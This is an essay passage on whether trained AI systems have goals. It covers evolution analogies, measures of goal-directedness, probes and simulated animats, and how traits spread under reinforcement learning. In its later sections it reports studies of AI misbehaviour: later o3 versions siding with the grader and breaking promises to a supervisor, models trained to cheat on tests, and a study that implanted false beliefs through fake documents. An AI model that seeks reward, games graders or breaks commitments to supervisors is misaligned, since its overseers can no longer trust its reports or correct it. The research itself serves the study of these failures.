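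The third view fits the products of training fairly well. Suppose part of a model checks the model's arithmetic, and training preserved that part because checked answers earned more reward. The part is then still there because it checks arithmetic. On a strict selected-effect account, the part might have no function, because training adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among competing copies, but it would have one on the looser account.

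### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Some of them use human evolution to argue that training could easily produce such a system:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes.
2. It produced people who want food, sex and children, which used to help spread genes, but hardly anyone wants to spread genes for its own sake.
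3. When circumstances changed, people kept pursuing what they wanted, even in ways that did not spread their genes.
4. Training favours AI systems for scoring well by some criterion.
5. So a trained system may want things that went with high scores in training, and may go on pursuing them when they no longer do.

The AI researcher Nate Soares gave a version of this argument, which *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes and disputes. His example of the third step is contraception. People became able to reason about genetic fitness, but they did not start having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

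Critics object that humans cannot be misaligned with evolution because evolution has no goals. It is plausible that evolution has none, since fitness need not be a target. But the argument they object to does not require evolution to have a goal. Its first step concerns only what selection favoured, and a process can favour things by a criterion without aiming at anything, as a sieve does.

Calling an AI system "misaligned" requires a standard, which its developers supply. In this respect they are more like a dog breeder than like evolution. A breeder who wants calm dogs and breeds from those that don't bark at strangers may end up with dogs that are too frightened to bark. We can see what went wrong by comparing the dogs with what she wanted, without assuming that evolution wanted anything.

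Another objection is that humans are an evolutionary success. *Evolution Solved Alignment* measures success by the number of copies of human genes and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. On this view, it doesn't matter what people want as long as the score is high. If minds like ours had usually drifted away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by extinct intelligent species.

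A commenter on the essay replied that selection favours genes for their share of the gene pool, not their total number, and gave an example. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. If the habitat can support only a fixed population, A spreads to everyone and B disappears, even if this drives the species extinct. The essayist answered that, by that measure, a gene could count as a complete success by spreading to everyone while the population fell from a million to ten.

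Defectors in the prisoner's dilemma have the same strange kind of success, spreading while mean fitness falls. The commenter also had a good reason to reject the large human population as the standard. If we decide what a search was for by looking at its result, no search can ever produce the wrong thing. The standard has to come from how selection works, and many people fall short of it by knowingly leaving fewer copies of their genes than they could.

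A stronger objection is that AI training differs from evolution. Evolution selects genomes, and people then learn much of what they want during their lifetimes. It is hard to see how a genome could specify an idea as abstract as genetic fitness so that everyone would adopt it. Training adjusts a model's weights directly, and the model may already have the relevant concepts from its training text. Evolution's failure to make people want fitness is therefore weak evidence of how often training will fail.

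The mathematics of the two processes is more similar than their mechanisms. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how reinforcement learning changes the probability that a model will produce a given attempt at a task. In simplified form:

- change in probability = learning rate × current probability × advantage + random noise

Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator equations, to describe how variants spread in a population. Training differs partly because an attempt's advantage also depends on how far the lessons from other attempts carry over to it. Rewarding a model for one well-written program may make it more likely to write similar programs it has never tried, whereas one bacterium's success does not directly multiply bacteria that merely resemble it.

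The argument still supports a modest claim, that a process that selects by a criterion can produce agents that pursue something else, as humans do. To find out how often this happens in AI, researchers have to study AI. The agent that ran past its intended goal is one case, and Brown and Young (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in turn, using over 100 training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that the agents often show unintended goal-directed behaviour outside their training conditions.

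### Inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour

These results depend on researchers being able to tell what an agent's goal is. One method is to suppose that the agent is pursuing a particular outcome and see how well this predicts its choices. Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2024, and Rajcic and Søgaard describe and criticise it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The measure uses a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. A system is goal-directed toward that function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to maximise the function.

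Suppose a mouse in a maze comes to a series of junctions with two exits, one of which leads toward cheese. We predict its choices by treating it as an imperfect cheese-seeker and giving the turn toward the cheese whatever probability fits best. We can then calculate how much better this prediction is than assuming that the mouse chooses at random:

| How often the mouse turns toward the cheese | Improvement over assuming random choice, in bits per junction |
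|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

The same calculation for the game-playing agent shows the limits of the method. While the coin was always on the right, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predicted every move equally well. Trainers could tell the two apart only by moving the coin. Rajcic and Søgaard add that we can always make a goal more specific. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or this piece now.

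The measure also has trouble when the object being sought is missing. If someone takes the cheese out of the maze, no turn is better than any other for getting it, so the mouse scores zero. But the mouse may be searching hard, like the cat at the empty mousehole. We could test it in a maze that contains cheese, but then we are again defining its present goal by what it would do in other circumstances.

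An agent's abilities complicate the measure too. A stone cannot move toward cheese, so it does as well as it can by staying still. To account for this, Tom Everitt and colleagues later proposed first testing what a system can do, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities on a task. This would distinguish a mouse that can't find its way from one that isn't hungry.

The last difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard raise involves two mice that want the same cheese. The best move for each may depend on what the other does, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score measures only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen.

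This conclusion is too strong. A calculation can be impractical even when it has a definite answer, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a failure to measure something does not show that it is absent. A measurement can also depend on a choice without being arbitrary. The length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but surveyors who use the same ruler should agree. Their examples do show that a score means little unless researchers state which outcomes and environments they considered.

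### A formal version of the intentional stance

The intentional stance allows an observer to ascribe beliefs as well as goals, which makes behaviour even harder to interpret. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work out how many interpretations are possible. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment for it:

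1. The environment receives the system's actions and sends back what the system senses.
2. At each step it also registers success or no success, which the system cannot observe directly.
3. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once.

Suppose an observer imagines an environment and a standard of success. If no other policy would be more likely to succeed there than the system's own, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. The imagined environment can be completely different from the real one.

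McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be a trivial one in which success never happens and every policy is therefore equally good. They also prove that an interpretation can make a policy the only best one exactly when that policy is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is best, each of those is equally good. For any deterministic policy, there is a possible environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible.

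By this method, we can interpret a stone as wanting something and believing that it will never get it if it moves.

Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. The agent needs to succeed only once. On its first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise, it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, so the agent should always choose B. An observer who looked only at this choice might conclude that the agent believed it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

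These results are a serious problem for anyone who defines a goal as whatever a system's behaviour is optimal for, but less of a problem for Dennett, who requires an interpretation to be useful. "The mouse wants cheese" helps us predict what it will do in a new maze, whereas "the mouse wants to make exactly the moves it makes" predicts nothing until we have listed the moves. McGregor and colleagues agree that their theory cannot yet determine which interpretations are better, and suspect that doing so will require considering limits on a system's memory and computing power.

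They also leave out how a system thinks of its goal. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both are true of the same jars. Similarly, a man can want to meet the new mayor but not his old rival, even if they are the same person. To distinguish these goals, we would have to know something about what happens inside him.

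### Looking for goals inside a machine

Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, which they cannot do with every connection in a mouse's brain. A common tool is a probe, a program that learns to predict some property of a network from its weights or internal activity. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, for example, trained probes to distinguish networks by how sparse their training rewards had been, on the theory that sparser rewards produce more goal-directed systems.

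Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

The experiment shows only that these probes failed. Unless the same network could do both tasks, we could find out which one it had learned by running it on examples of each. The weights must then contain the difference in some form, because they determine what the network does with any input. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, since the networks did not have to act, correct errors or choose means to an end.

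A better argument is that a goal can depend on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If its goal is cheese, that must be partly because of its surroundings or its history. The example raises the same problem as Fodor's frog, and a defender of inner representations could reply that the mouse's goal is simply something yellow.

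They also cite experiments in which brain cells in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task, whatever the destination. They take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. But a mouse that tracks its progress has an inner state that can be wrong and may guide its next move, which seems closer to representing a goal than to reacting to a cue.

### Simulated animals with different brains

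Even complete knowledge of an agent's simple brain may not settle whether the agent has goals. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, examined "animats", artificial animals that evolved on a computer. Blocks fell toward an animat one at a time, and it could move left or right to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The program selected the animats that did this best, and their genes mutated at random. Each animat's brain had up to eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements.

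After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. An observer would naturally say that all these animats were trying to catch small blocks, but their brains differed. In six of the 13 populations, some elements fed signals back to one another, while in the other seven, signals passed only from the sensors toward the motors.

Albantakis thinks this difference matters because a goal must mean something to the system itself. She relies on integrated information theory, which its supporters developed to explain consciousness. According to the theory, a group of elements forms a single whole only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by them. A one-way chain fails this condition because its first element receives nothing from the others. For Albantakis, a brain wired this way is a cascade of switches, and only an observer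 can treat it as one thing with a goal.

She does not claim that the other six had goals. On her view, integration is necessary but far from sufficient, and she expects that a system would need far more mechanisms than an animat has to have goals of its own. In a harder version of the task, which needed more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains. She suggests that integration saves elements and connections in complicated environments, though in principle a one-way brain with enough elements could do any task equally well.

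Her requirement is hard to defend without accepting the theory behind it. If two animats would move identically whatever blocks fell, it is not obvious why feedback between two elements should give one a better claim to having a goal. The views differ widely on the animats. On a behavioural view, all 13 have the same goal. On the selected-effect account, all 13 brains have the same function, because the program selected them for the same result. On the view that a goal needs a representation, probably none has one. Even larger animats, in a similar task, carried only about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond what their sensors were currently registering.

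### Whether a language model acts on a represented aim

Large language models are much better candidates for representing an outcome. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's model o3 acted on their beliefs about what a grader would reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking. A model can earn high rewards without reward-seeking, just as an animal can have many young without thinking about fitness.

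In ordinary training, a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, provided the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They wrote a large number of fake articles, papers and textbook passages in which the grader preferred one way of doing something and another authority, such as the model's users, preferred the opposite.
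2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, which did not mention the preferences.
4. They subtracted how often the second copy used the first method from how often the first copy did. A large positive difference meant that the models sided with the grader.

The researchers put the beliefs in through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

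The first tests concerned harmless choices of style, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a repeated operation in a program. The researchers used several versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU regulation, the differences stayed small and changed comparatively little from version to version. So the models had not just become more obedient to authorities in general.

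Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
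|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the separate percentages. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified official reports.

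They also checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three copies of another model, each to flatter a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each copy favoured. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests favoured the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

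The experiment resembles Dickinson's work with rats. If we change which lever delivers food and a rat changes levers, it was probably pressing to get the food. The later version of o3 likewise changed what it did when the researchers gave it false beliefs about what would earn approval. This is good evidence that it had the kind of inner state that understanding a goal requires, and much better evidence than anyone has for a lineage.

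The work by Højmark and colleagues falls short of Dickinson's full test, because they didn't make the model stop valuing approval to see whether its behaviour changed. A fixed habit of doing whatever graders are said to prefer could produce the same results. They also don't try to distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

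Reward-seeking may also be limited to some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of their model Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests only when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

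These results complicate the comparison with human evolution. People mostly pursue things that used to go with fitness rather than fitness itself. The later version of o3 seems to have moved toward the criterion that selected it, and it went against its developers' wishes for that reason. A comparable person would care about copies of his genes and not about his children. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should expect related systems that pursue their own selection in other ways. A trained system can therefore fail its developers by pursuing the criterion too faithfully as well as by ignoring it.

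### How traits spread during training

A tendency to please graders can become more common even if nothing in the training process aims to produce it. Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model", in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. Which patterns become common also depends on how likely each was at the start.

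Price's equation describes this as well as it describes finches. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that each training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8. Some of the answers also have a confident tone, which the grader ignores:

| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 30% | 36% |
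| Correct and not confident | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong and confident | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong and not confident | 40% | 32% |

The share of confident answers rises from 40% to 44% because confident answers are more often correct. Their confidence is like the colour of the green balls in Sober's toy, which reach the bottom because they are small. In Price's equation, the increase is the covariance between an answer's relative success and its tone, which is 0.04. The transmission term is zero because each kind of answer keeps its tone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial system with a real training algorithm. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, negatively correlated traits became rarer, and the equation closely matched the changes.

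Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research take up the same question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, for example, that a model can succeed at a task either by a trick that works only there or by a general habit of working out what the grader wants. At first, any such trick is 1,000 times as likely as the habit. Each of 100 training steps multiplies the weight of any strategy that it rewards by 1.1. If every step uses the same task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. If the steps are divided equally among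 ten tasks, each with its own trick, the habit is rewarded at all 100 steps and each trick at only ten. The habit then gains on each trick by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and ends up roughly five times as likely as any one of them.

This assumes that the habit transfers perfectly between tasks and that the tricks don't transfer at all. *Physics of RL* reports the same tendency in a toy model, where reward-seeking came to dominate if the training was varied enough, even when it began as a very unlikely way of reasoning.

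This mathematics requires only strategies with different probabilities and a rule that makes some of them more likely, so it applies whether or not the training process has a goal. The shares in the table would change in the same way if a faulty program assigned the rewards and no one had intended the result. A trait also does not have to be a goal to spread. Redwood Research uses the word "motivations" for a way of predicting what a model will do, and one of its examples is a motivation to put a closing bracket after an opening one.
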